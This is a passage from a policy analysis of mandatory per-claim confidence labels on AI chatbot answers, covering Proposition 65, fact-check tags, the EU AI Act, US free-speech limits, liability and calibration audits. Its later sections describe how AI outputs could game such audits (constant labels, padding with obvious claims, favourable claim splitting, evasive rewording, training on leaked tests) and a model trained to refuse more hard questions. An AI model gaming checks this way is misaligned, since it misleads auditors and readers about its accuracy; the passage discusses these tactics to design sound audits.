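Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986, shows how such over-caution develops. Businesses with ten or more employees must warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. A company that leaves out a warning must prove that the exposure is too small to need one, which for cancer means no more than one extra case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. Penalties can reach $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens who sue can keep a quarter of them.

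An unnecessary warning, by contrast, costs a company very little. Suppose a product without a warning has a 2% chance of attracting a lawsuit that costs $60,000. Leaving out the warning then costs $1,200 on average, so the company should add it if it expects to lose less than that in sales, even when the product is almost certainly safe. Adding the warning also saves the cost of testing.

Californians see chemical warnings in car parks, hotels and amusement parks. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when the beans are roasted. The state exempted coffee the next year. Federal courts have also blocked some of the warnings as compelled speech. A shopper who sees the same warning on a dangerous product and a harmless one can't use it to choose between them.

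However, Proposition 65 seems to have changed products. The Silent Spring Institute, which researches links between chemicals and health, interviewed people from 32 manufacturers and retailers, and 78% said the law had prompted them to change their ingredients. Companies willing to discuss the law may not be typical, and a new ingredient isn't always safer than the old one. But a manufacturer can still decide to remove a chemical to avoid printing a warning, even if most shoppers would ignore that warning.

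Over-caution would be easier to penalise in confidence labels than in Proposition 65 warnings, because a probability can be measurably too low.

### Fact-check tags and "AI-generated" notices

News labels are more like labels on AI answers than food labels are, because readers use them to decide what to believe. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that tagging some false headlines made the untagged ones seem more credible. In one experiment, they asked people which headlines they would consider sharing on social media.

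| Tags people saw | False headlines with a "false" tag | False headlines with no tag |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% |
| "False" on most false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "False" on most false headlines, "true" on most true ones | 13.7% | 26.9% |

With only "false" tags, people were more willing to share the false headlines that the fact-checkers had missed, apparently because they assumed that someone had checked them. If fact-checkers tag a share f of the false headlines, the overall rate of sharing falls only when

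16.1f + 36.2(1 − f) < 29.8

or when f is above about 32%. This assumes that the two rates stay the same however many headlines have tags, which is unlikely to be exactly true. But it shows that tags can backfire if they miss most of the errors.

This effect is a problem for displays that mark only doubtful claims, although such displays reduce clutter and fatigue. A misconception that a model repeats consistently gets a high score and therefore no mark, and readers may trust it more because other claims are marked. In the experiment, adding "true" tags removed the effect, presumably because a headline without a tag then looked unchecked. This result favours labelling every claim in an AI answer, or at least showing which claims the system has not assessed.

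*AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise* (Irfan, 2026) warns that labels on AI-generated images and video can give the same false reassurance. It proposes that regulators measure how many people draw the wrong conclusion from unlabelled material, and cites a research review that found warnings about misinformation generally work.

Notices that AI wrote a text have had weaker and less consistent effects. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read AI-written arguments about subjects such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written the argument, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The labels changed who people thought the author was, but did not significantly change their support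 for the policy, how accurate they thought the argument was, or whether they would share it.

The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI. The researchers also deliberately chose subjects on which few people have strong views, so the results may not apply to more divisive ones.

Other experiments did find an effect, though not a very useful one. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which people rated headlines less accurate when they were labelled AI-generated, even if the headlines were true. In the paper's own experiment, 40 people read news articles with no notice, a one-line notice or a detailed notice about how the newsroom had used AI. Only the detailed notice reduced trust and willingness to subscribe. Both notices made people more likely to look up an article's source, the detailed one more so.

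A notice about a text's origin can make readers warier and may even make them check it, but it doesn't help them decide which sentence to check.

### How claim labels compare

Nutrition labelling is the most successful of these rules. It has four advantages: the quantity can be measured, there is a standard test, the list of items is short, and producers can improve the product. The table compares nutrition labelling with expert uncertainty terms and labels on AI claims.

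| | Nutrition labels | IPCC and intelligence terms | Labels on AI claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity to measure | Contents of a package | Whether events happen, sometimes decades later | How often claims with the same score are true |
| Standard test | Laboratory analysis | None required | None yet |
| Number of labels | About 15 per product | Key findings or major judgements | About 25 per long answer |
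| What producers can improve | Recipe | Research and review | Model, search and scoring |

Claim labels compare worst with earlier labels on the number of items that need labelling. A food company tests a recipe once and prints the same figures on millions of packages, whereas a chatbot writes new claims for every user. Each answer may contain not many more claims than a cereal box has figures, but nobody can test every answer as a laboratory tests a recipe.

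Confidence labels are harder to check than food labels because a laboratory can measure what is in a single soup, while an auditor can judge confidence labels only across many claims. The Canadian study shows that such an audit is possible, but subject experts had to establish what had happened, and they could not settle every case.

A standard test is the easiest of the four to supply, since a government can create one. Official bodies did this for food laboratories by choosing the methods and the tolerances. The IPCC and the US intelligence agencies lack such a test. Their rules about words are detailed but don't require anyone to find out whether the words match events.

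### Could labels work if readers ignore them?

The history of trans fat labelling and Proposition 65 suggests that a mandate could make AI answers more accurate even for people who never look at the labels. A provider that has to print 45% beside a claim may prefer to search for a source first, remove the claim, or train a better model. If this happened on a large scale, the disappointing results of experiments on readers would matter much less.

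The effect could come from simple editing. Suppose an answer has eight claims that are each 95% likely to be true and two that are each 50% likely. It contains 1.4 false claims on average:

8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.4

If the provider removes the two doubtful claims, the average number of errors falls to 0.4, but the reader also loses one true claim on average, and it may have been the one they needed. If the provider instead looks up the two claims and corrects them, errors fall at least as much and the reader loses no true claims, but the provider has to pay for the search.

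AI companies already have reasons to reduce errors, so labels would have to add to that pressure, perhaps by making weaknesses easy to compare. If one company's chatbot showed twice as many doubtful claims as another's on the same medical questions, hospitals and journalists would notice even if most patients did not. No experiment appears to have tested whether this would lead companies to reduce errors.

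An AI provider can also respond to labels by changing its scoring formula, which is easier than improving its answers. This can raise a claim's score from 45% to 85% without changing the answer. By contrast, a food manufacturer has to use less salt to report a lower salt figure, because a laboratory can test the food. Labels would push AI providers to improve their answers only if someone outside the company regularly compared the scores with the facts.

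## What AI transparency law requires now, and the legal limits on requiring more

No current AI transparency law seems to require confidence scores that an outside auditor could compare with the facts. The main statutes make companies disclose that AI produced something, or how accurate a system is overall, but not how likely a particular sentence is to be true. In the United States, a law that went further would probably face a free-speech challenge, and a court could well block it for some kinds of claim. Labels would also affect who pays when a chatbot gets something wrong.

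### What companies must disclose, and to whom

| Rule | Who gets the information | What it concerns | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | People using a chatbot | They are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Anyone with detection software | AI made the content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Readers and viewers | AI made a deepfake, or an unreviewed text on a matter of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
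| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Deployers of high-risk systems | The system's accuracy | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California's SB 942 | Viewers, listeners and users of a detection tool | AI made an image, video or recording | 2 August 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Readers, viewers and platforms | AI made the content | 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Users | The service uses AI, and AI made the content | 22 January 2026 |

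Only Articles 13 and 15 of the EU Act concern accuracy, and they don't yet apply.

### Europe's notices about origin

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out the duties in Article 50. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must add machine-readable marks to its output. Deployers must label deepfakes and some published text, and must tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

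Under these rules, the Eiffel Tower answer would come with a hidden mark of its origin and one notice that the chatbot is an AI. Neither would single out the false claim about the first sketch.

The notice's purpose sounds closer to that of a confidence label. The European Commission says it should help people avoid overreliance and "calibrate their trust" in what they read. But one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. Reminders will probably be needed in riskier settings such as health, legal and financial advice, though they would repeat only that the user is talking to an AI. The guidelines also warn that too many notices can cause "banner blindness", which labels on 25 claims per answer would presumably make worse.

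The rule on published text comes closest to addressing accuracy. A newspaper that publishes an AI-written article on public health must label it, unless a person has reviewed the article and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that the review must cover substance, including fact-checking, and that correcting the spelling is not enough. This exemption gives publishers a reason to check their articles, but a label shows only that nobody did a qualifying review, and the labelled article may be entirely accurate.

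The guidelines are not binding. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they apply only after formal adoption in every official language.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code that gives companies a recognised way to comply with the marking and labelling duties. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged the code adequate. Companies that don't sign have to show that they comply by other means, and can expect more requests for information. A similar code could help with confidence labels, since companies and officials could agree on technical details that would be hard to write into a statute. But the existing code only helps companies carry out duties already in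 the Act, and the Act does not require confidence labels.

### Accuracy figures for professional users

Articles 13 and 15 apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires providers to supply instructions that include the system's level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. The instructions go to the deployer, so an employer would receive them but a job applicant would not.

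The provider of a system that is right 82% of the time could therefore meet the duty to declare its accuracy by stating that single figure. The figure helps an employer choose between products but, like an 82% label on every claim, it doesn't show which outputs to doubt.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

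An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk simply because it answers questions. A company that adapts one for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, becomes its legal provider and takes on these duties. The original developer must then share known limitations and ways the system fails, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use, which it can do with a sentence in its terms.

### Does the AI Act already require warnings about uncertainty?

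Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act do not require an AI system to alert users when it is uncertain, although some research papers describe the Act as requiring this. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not add such a duty to those articles, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The misunderstanding probably comes from provisions that sound similar. Article 13 requires information that helps deployers interpret a system's output, "where applicable". Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A confidence score could help with this, but a provider could instead use training, a manual or another kind of explanation.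 The people overseeing the system are the deployer's staff, not members of the public.

The Act's general definition of transparency doesn't fill the gap. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025) quotes the definition from recital 27, part of the Act's introductory text. Under this definition, deployers should be told about a system's capabilities and limitations, and affected people about their rights.

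Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and "any other relevant performance metrics". Calibration could be one of these metrics, so providers of high-risk systems might eventually report it without a new law. But a duty to label each claim for the public would require amending the Act.

### California, China and South Korea

California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must offer a free tool for detecting their own AI-made content, embed hidden information about its origin, and let users add a visible mark. A later law, AB 853, delayed the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms from 2027. SB 942 applies to images, video and audio but not text, so it would not cover the Eiffel Tower answer.

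China's labelling measures require services that generate text, including chatbots, to add visible labels in many cases and hidden labels in file metadata. Social media and other platforms must also label posts according to how certain it is that AI made them. A post is labelled as AI-made if its metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-made if only the user has declared it, and as suspected AI-made if the platform merely detects signs of AI. A law can therefore require graded labels, but these three grades depend on a few observable facts about a post's origin, and no comparable set of facts would sort a chatbot's claims by how likely they are to be true.

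China separately requires generative AI providers to take effective measures to improve the accuracy and reliability of their output, but this duty does not require any label.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, and to label what it produces. For "high-impact" systems, in fields such as healthcare and lending, operators must also be ready to explain the main criteria behind a result, as far as technically possible. An explanation of why a system refused a loan is useful to the applicant, but it doesn't give the probability that the decision was right. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

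### The American test for compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that restrict it. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that compels a particular message, and few laws survive it. Required commercial disclosures face an easier test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that disclosure because the information was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

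*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows the limits of the easier *Zauderer* test. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Although the notice was true, the Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion is a controversial subject. The Court also rejected a separate notice for unlicensed clinics, partly because California had not shown that the harm the notice was meant to prevent was more than hypothetical.

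In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit appeals court considered a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Although the companies would have written the reports themselves, the court found that the reporting requirements probably compelled them to express views on contentious matters. It ordered the lower court to block those requirements.

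The Ninth Circuit's 2023 ruling on glyphosate, a weedkiller, comes closest to a dispute about probabilities. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic", which triggered a warning under California's Proposition 65, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and several other regulators disagreed. California offered a longer warning that mentioned both views. The judges rejected that version too, by two votes to one, because a sentence can be literally true and still mislead people about a scientific dispute.

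### Is a confidence score a fact or an opinion?

A state defending a labelling law would argue that the score is a fact about a product. The system gave the claim a score of 0.45, and that is true whether Eiffel or Koechlin drew the sketch. The state could compare the label to the calorie counts that a federal appeals court in 2009 allowed New York City to require on menus. It could also point out that the government would not choose the score, whereas California chose the wording of the glyphosate warning.

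A company would reply that readers take "45% likely to be true" as a judgement about the world, not as the output of a formula, and that it has to publish that judgement under its own name. This hardly matters for a claim about the height of a tower. But if an answer included "glyphosate causes cancer in humans" and the company had to print 30% beside it, the company would be taking a position in the same dispute that led a court to block California's warning. Letting companies choose the number may not be enough to make the law constitutional, because the companies in *X Corp.* could choose their words.

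The clearer a confidence label is, the more it looks like an opinion. "System score: 45" is easier to defend as a fact than "45% likely to be true", but readers learn little from it.

The law would also have to qualify for the *Zauderer* test, which courts developed for advertising and other commercial speech. A chatbot's answer about history or politics looks more like an article than an advert, even if the user pays for it. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of their past collections had gone to charity. Although the share was a plain number, the Court held that the state could not insert it into an appeal that was fully protected speech. The Court suggested that the state could publish the figures instead. That may be a safer approach to reporting how well a chatbot's confidence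 scores match the facts.

Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of the case to hold that it was. If courts decide that it isn't, a confidence label wouldn't interrupt protected speech, but the company would still be forced to make a statement.

The number of labels required could also expose a law to challenge. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit found that Florida probably could not make social media platforms give users a detailed reason for every post they removed, because the burden was too great when YouTube alone had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter. The Fifth Circuit upheld a similar Texas rule, and in 2024 the Supreme Court set aside both decisions without settling whether such rules are too burdensome. An AI company could cite the estimate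 that scoring a billion answers by agreement would cost $20 million a day, though a state could respond that using the model's stated confidence would cost far less.

If *Zauderer* did not apply but the speech was still commercial, the state would have to prove that labels directly advance a substantial interest. The experiments on readers would then be relevant evidence, but they do not strongly support the state, because labels often did not make people more accurate.

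A narrow law seems much more likely to survive a court challenge than a general one. A state could require confidence scores on what a shop's chatbot tells customers about prices, refunds or product safety, where the speech is commercial and the facts are rarely controversial. A law requiring scores on every claim about every subject would probably be struck down, at least for political and disputed scientific claims. Exempting controversial subjects would not easily solve this, because the state would have to decide which subjects are controversial, and the exemption would itself be a rule based on the content of speech.

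State laws also face opposition from the federal government. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws whose disclosure requirements might violate the First Amendment.

### Limits in Europe

EU law also protects freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but it allows restrictions that are proportionate to a legitimate aim. The EU used this reasoning in the Omnibus to justify a new ban, which it called closely tailored, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The EU's Court of Justice upheld large health warnings on cigarette packets in 2016.

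The legality of a labelling duty would therefore depend less on whether a score is an opinion than on whether labelling works well enough to justify the burden. A duty limited to medical answers would be easier to defend than one that also covered film trivia. A single member state would have less freedom to impose such a duty, because the AI Act is meant to prevent member states from restricting AI systems in ways it does not explicitly allow.

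### Would a low score protect the company?

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot told a grieving customer that travelers could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

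The customer had to show that it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. A label of "55% likely to be true" would have made that harder. But the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another, even though the chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy. Air Canada could have checked its own policy, so a tribunal might also treat a low score on a claim about that policy as an admission that the airline had not done so.

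Warnings helped the company more in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader who saw the disclaimers and the chatbot's warnings in the conversation would not have taken the output as fact. The journalist had not believed it.

A claim-level label could help or hurt a company in a case like this. If ChatGPT had printed 30% beside the accusation, readers would have had more reason to doubt it, which would have helped OpenAI. But a public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it, and a 30% score looks like a written record of serious doubt. Courts would have to decide whether a number produced by software can count as a company's state of mind.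 A cautious provider would probably delete such accusations instead of labelling them, which would often be better.

Disclaimers may protect AI companies less elsewhere. In September 2025, a Hamburg court barred xAI from spreading a false claim by its chatbot Grok about the campaign group Campact's funding, and treated the claim as xAI's own.

### Would a high score count as a promise?

A single false claim doesn't show that its 95% label was wrong, so a user who sued over one error would struggle to prove that the company had broken a promise about accuracy. The user could more easily argue that the high score made it reasonable to rely on the claim. A company could face this argument often, because if it prints 95% beside a million claims and the labels are perfectly calibrated, 50,000 of the claims will be false.

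Regulators can look at the pattern instead, and they already treat accuracy figures as claims that need evidence. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent tests on general text, the tool was 53% accurate. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI summaries of patients' records to hospitals and had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, and the company denied wrongdoing.

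Both cases concerned advertised averages, but the reasoning would extend to labels. If claims marked 95% were true only 80% of the time, the labels would be misleading about the product. EU consumer law could lead to the same result because it prohibits misleading statements about a service's main characteristics, according to the European Commission.

Compensation for physical harm is less certain. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and a warning can't make a defective product safe. But the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In a 2021 case under the old rules, the Court of Justice held that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes,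 and a reader who did so was hurt. A chatbot company would probably cite that case, while an injured user would argue that the software was defective because it produced harmful advice and gave it a 95% confidence score.

These uncertainties would affect the scores companies assign. A company worried that a high score could be treated as a promise would lower its scores, and one worried that a low score could be treated as an admission of doubt would raise them or delete the claim. A labelling law could reduce both pressures by stating that a single false claim with a high score is not in itself a breach, and that a low score does not excuse a company for failing to check facts within its control.

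## Testing and enforcing a duty to label

To enforce a labelling duty, a regulator would have to check hundreds or thousands of claims at a time. The statistics are well understood, and a large company could afford the test. Deciding which claims are true is harder, and a company that knows how the test works could pass it with labels that give readers very little information. The regulator would also have few published results to build on. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

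### An audit in five steps

1. Collect questions. Some should come from real users, with personal details removed, and some from a list that the regulator keeps secret. The auditor asks them through ordinary accounts, so that the company can't recognise the test and take extra care over it.
2. Split the answers into claims with the reference splitter, and save the list.
3. Have people check whether each claim was true on the day of the answer, without showing them the labels.
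4. Group the claims by label.
5. Compare each label with the share of its claims that were true.

Saving the list of claims prevents arguments later, because splitting the same answer again can produce a different list. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran the VeriScore splitter twice on the same answers in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, and it produced identical lists less than half the time.

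A random sample of claims would contain many labeled 95% and few labeled 50%, so the auditor should draw a set number from each label. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a sample can still give an unbiased estimate of a model's overall accuracy if each group is weighted by its real size. But drawing equal numbers makes the estimate less precise. With 200 checked answers from GPT-5.5, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points when every confidence group supplied the same number of answers, and 2.5 points when larger groups supplied more.

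### How many claims to check

For a label p and a margin of error E, the number of independent claims needed for 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

Confirming a 90% label to within 3 points therefore takes 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 claims.

Claims from the same answer are not independent. If a chatbot confuses two people with the same name, it may get most of a biography wrong. Survey statisticians allow for this with a design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models:

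design effect = 1 + (claims per answer − 1) × correlation between them

With 25 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the auditor needs about 1,306 claims instead of 384. Testing five label levels in each of ten topics requires 50 groups of that size, or about 65,000 claims.

The correlation of 0.1 is a guess and may be too low. *Who Gets Named* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt, which made 2,400 observations equivalent to only 407 independent ones. That study examined whether models named individual people, not whether claims were true, but the same correlation in a labelling audit would raise the total to about 138,000.

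Checking claims is expensive. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, paid about $7.50 to have three professional annotators check each claim from AI answers. At that price, checking 65,000 claims would cost about $490,000 for each model.

The auditor can cut this cost a lot by collecting many more chatbot answers, at a fraction of a cent each, and checking only one claim per label in each answer. That largely removes the clustering and brings the total down to 50 × 384 = 19,200 claims, or about $144,000. The real saving would be smaller than these figures suggest, because someone who has researched one claim can often check its neighbour quickly. The auditor would also have to give claims from longer answers more weight, which makes the estimates somewhat less precise.

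These totals are calculated as if every label were 90%. Testing a 50% label to the same margin takes 1,067 independent claims. For labels near 100%, a 3-point margin is too wide. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) estimates that between 0.85% and 4.3% of the claims in news answers from four 2026 models were false, so many claims would deserve a label of about 99%. If only 96% of the claims labelled 99% are true, the label is still within the 3-point margin, but readers face four times as many errors as it implies. Testing a 99% label to within half a point takes about 1,500 independent claims.

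Testing by topic requires more claims, but it is worth doing because an average can hide a pattern of errors. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, but whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. An overall calibration test would not detect this. The paper's audit method can, but only if the auditor has chosen features that expose the pattern.

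Fifty separate tests also produce false alarms. Even if every label were perfect, two or three groups would probably miss the margin by chance, so one failed group should lead to a retest rather than a fine. Dey and colleagues point out that a pass doesn't prove the labels are good either, because a small test can miss a large error.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose the person or software checking the claims accepts a share s of the true ones and wrongly accepts a share α of the false ones. If the real accuracy is θ, the audit will measure

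q = sθ + α(1 − θ)

The table shows the result when the checker gets 5% of claims wrong in each direction.

| Real accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 94.1% |
| 95% | 90.5% |
| 80% | 77.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% |

A perfectly calibrated 95% label would therefore fail a 3-point test, because the checker would reject about 9.5 of every 100 such claims, and half of those would be true. Testing a more accurate model requires a more accurate checker.

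Choi and colleagues give the correction, which is to solve the formula for θ:

θ = (q − α) / (s − α) = (0.905 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.95

This correction works only if the auditor knows the checker's error rates. If the auditor believed that the checker accepted 97% of true claims when it really accepted 95%, the company's corrected figure would be about 93%, which is two points too low.

Software would make checking cheaper, but it can be much less reliable when it rejects a claim than when it accepts one. Amatya and colleagues had two people judge 300 claims that VeriScore had already checked. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The choice of evidence mattered even more. When the researchers checked biography claims against Wikipedia instead of web search results, measured accuracy fell by about 20 points for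 the models that wrote long answers, so whether a label passes could depend on the source used to check it.

An AI judge also needs human checks to establish its error rates, and these can cancel out the saving from using it. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model and a judge on multiple-choice questions, and only six needed fewer human checks than having people mark a random sample. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it would have taken four times as many human checks as marking a random sample. AI judges are a little more promising for claims that are expensive to check. At $7.50 per human check, five of those six pairings would have saved money after the cost of running the judge.

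### Disputed claims and who decides

Many claims never get a verdict. Of the 1,913 claims that Niwa and colleagues checked, the evidence supported 49% and contradicted 13%. Annotators couldn't find enough information to judge another 29%, and the remaining 9% were opinions or otherwise uncheckable. Accuracy was 79% among the claims that got a verdict. Including the 29% would put it anywhere from 53%, if all of them were false, to 86%, if all were true. The questions concerned misleading posts on Japanese social media, which are probably harder to check than most, and older models wrote many of the answers. Still, a 3-point margin means little when nearly a third of the checkable claims have no verdict. An audit should at least publish the share of checkable claims without a verdict for each label.

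Experts also disagree about claims they can research. In the tests by Wilde and colleagues, agreement between specialists with fact-checking experience was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. Most disputes were about how strictly to judge a claim. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires. NewsBench sends disputes to a senior expert and counts ambiguous claims as true. In a labelling audit, counting them as true would help overconfident companies and make cautious ones look underconfident. *VeriTrail* (2025) suggests recording how the annotators' judgements were distributed, as well as the single verdict. An audit could then count a claim as 0.7 if seven of ten annotators accepted it.

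Allowing appeals would help a regulator judge claims correctly. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI research reports in their own fields. The specialists got only 60.8% of the hidden test claims right, most of which contained planted errors. Software agents then challenged the specialists' verdicts with evidence, and the specialists decided each dispute. After four rounds, the specialists were right on 90.9%. A regulator could let companies challenge verdicts in the same way. But overconfident companies would mostly contest verdicts of "false", so the regulator should also review a random sample of the verdicts that nobody challenges.

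Facts that change are easier to handle. The answers to 46% of the questions in the Japanese study could change over time, so Niwa and colleagues dated every verdict and used only evidence available by that date. They also limited the evidence to a fixed list of 1,397 web domains, including government bodies, universities, newspapers and listed companies. A published list makes verdicts repeatable, but whoever writes it influences which claims are judged true. Ministries shouldn't control the list for claims about their own record. It would be safer to give that job to an independent body with experts of different political views, as NewsBench requires for its panels.

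### Complying on paper

A company could pass a calibration test by labeling every claim with its AI's average accuracy. The usual remedy is a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, which rewards honest probabilities. The regulator could require a better Brier score than the best constant label would get on the same claims, along with a minimum AUROC. The minimum AUROC is hard to set, because 0.8 would have failed nearly every text-only method in the Bouchard study, while a much lower one would allow labels that hardly help.

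Padding an answer with obvious claims makes even that minimum easier to meet. If a chatbot labels 100 claims 80% and 80 of them are true, the labels have an AUROC of 0.5. Adding 100 obviously true claims labelled 99% raises the AUROC to 0.78, although the original labels are as uninformative as before. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed how easily a model can produce such claims. Asked for obvious facts about the footballer Adil Rami, a chatbot wrote that he "is part of a football squad" and "is a player in a football league". Models trained to write like this can get more than 80% of their claims marked true while giving readers almost no information.

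Their remedy, CORE, removes repeated claims and gives little weight to obvious ones. Unless the auditor adds a relevance filter, it can still count surprising facts that have nothing to do with the question. Less relevant facts can appear even when no one intends to cheat. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), training a model only for accuracy raised the share of true claims by 24.7 points, but its answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, partly because some of the facts were less relevant. Relevance filters also make mistakes. In the human check by Amatya and colleagues, only 55% of the claims that a filter removed were irrelevant. A simpler approach is to separate out the claims that directly answer the question and test them as a group. Only a quarter of the claims in the Japanese study were of this kind, so the auditor would need to collect more answers.

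Companies could also split sentences in their own favour, dividing the true parts into many claims and leaving the false part as one. A compulsory reference splitter prevents this, but a company could still train its chatbot to write sentences that the splitter divides in the company's favour. The splitter also needs to preserve words that show how certain a claim is or where it came from. Tran and colleagues warn that splitting too finely weakens these qualifiers, which makes the checker's scores less reliable.

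Rewording is harder to police because it is often good behaviour. The chatbot could replace "Gustave Eiffel drew the first sketch" with "Eiffel is often credited with the first sketch", which is true whoever drew it, or "in 1889" with "in the late 1880s". *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) describes a system that deliberately makes claims less specific when their support is weak, which helps readers when the precise claim would be wrong. The regulator can best guard against evasive rewording by using a fixed set of questions, each with a list of facts that a good answer should contain. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) does this for motor racing, where timing data supply a complete list, and notes that a model could otherwise get a perfect score by stating one safe fact. Few other subjects have a complete list, and nobody can write one for a request for career advice.

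Refusing hard questions has a similar effect. After Amatya and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a method called FLAME, it declined 85% of one set of questions, up from 81%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 18% to 21.5%, but it answered no more of the whole set correctly. Companies should therefore report refusals by topic, all using the same questions. The figures don't show which refusals were justified, and a rule that penalised all refusals would encourage guessing.

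Companies can train on a fixed set of test questions once it leaks. Wilde and colleagues replace about 500 of their roughly 3,000 prompts each month. A labelling audit could do the same, while keeping enough old questions to compare results from one year to the next.

### Who would have to comply

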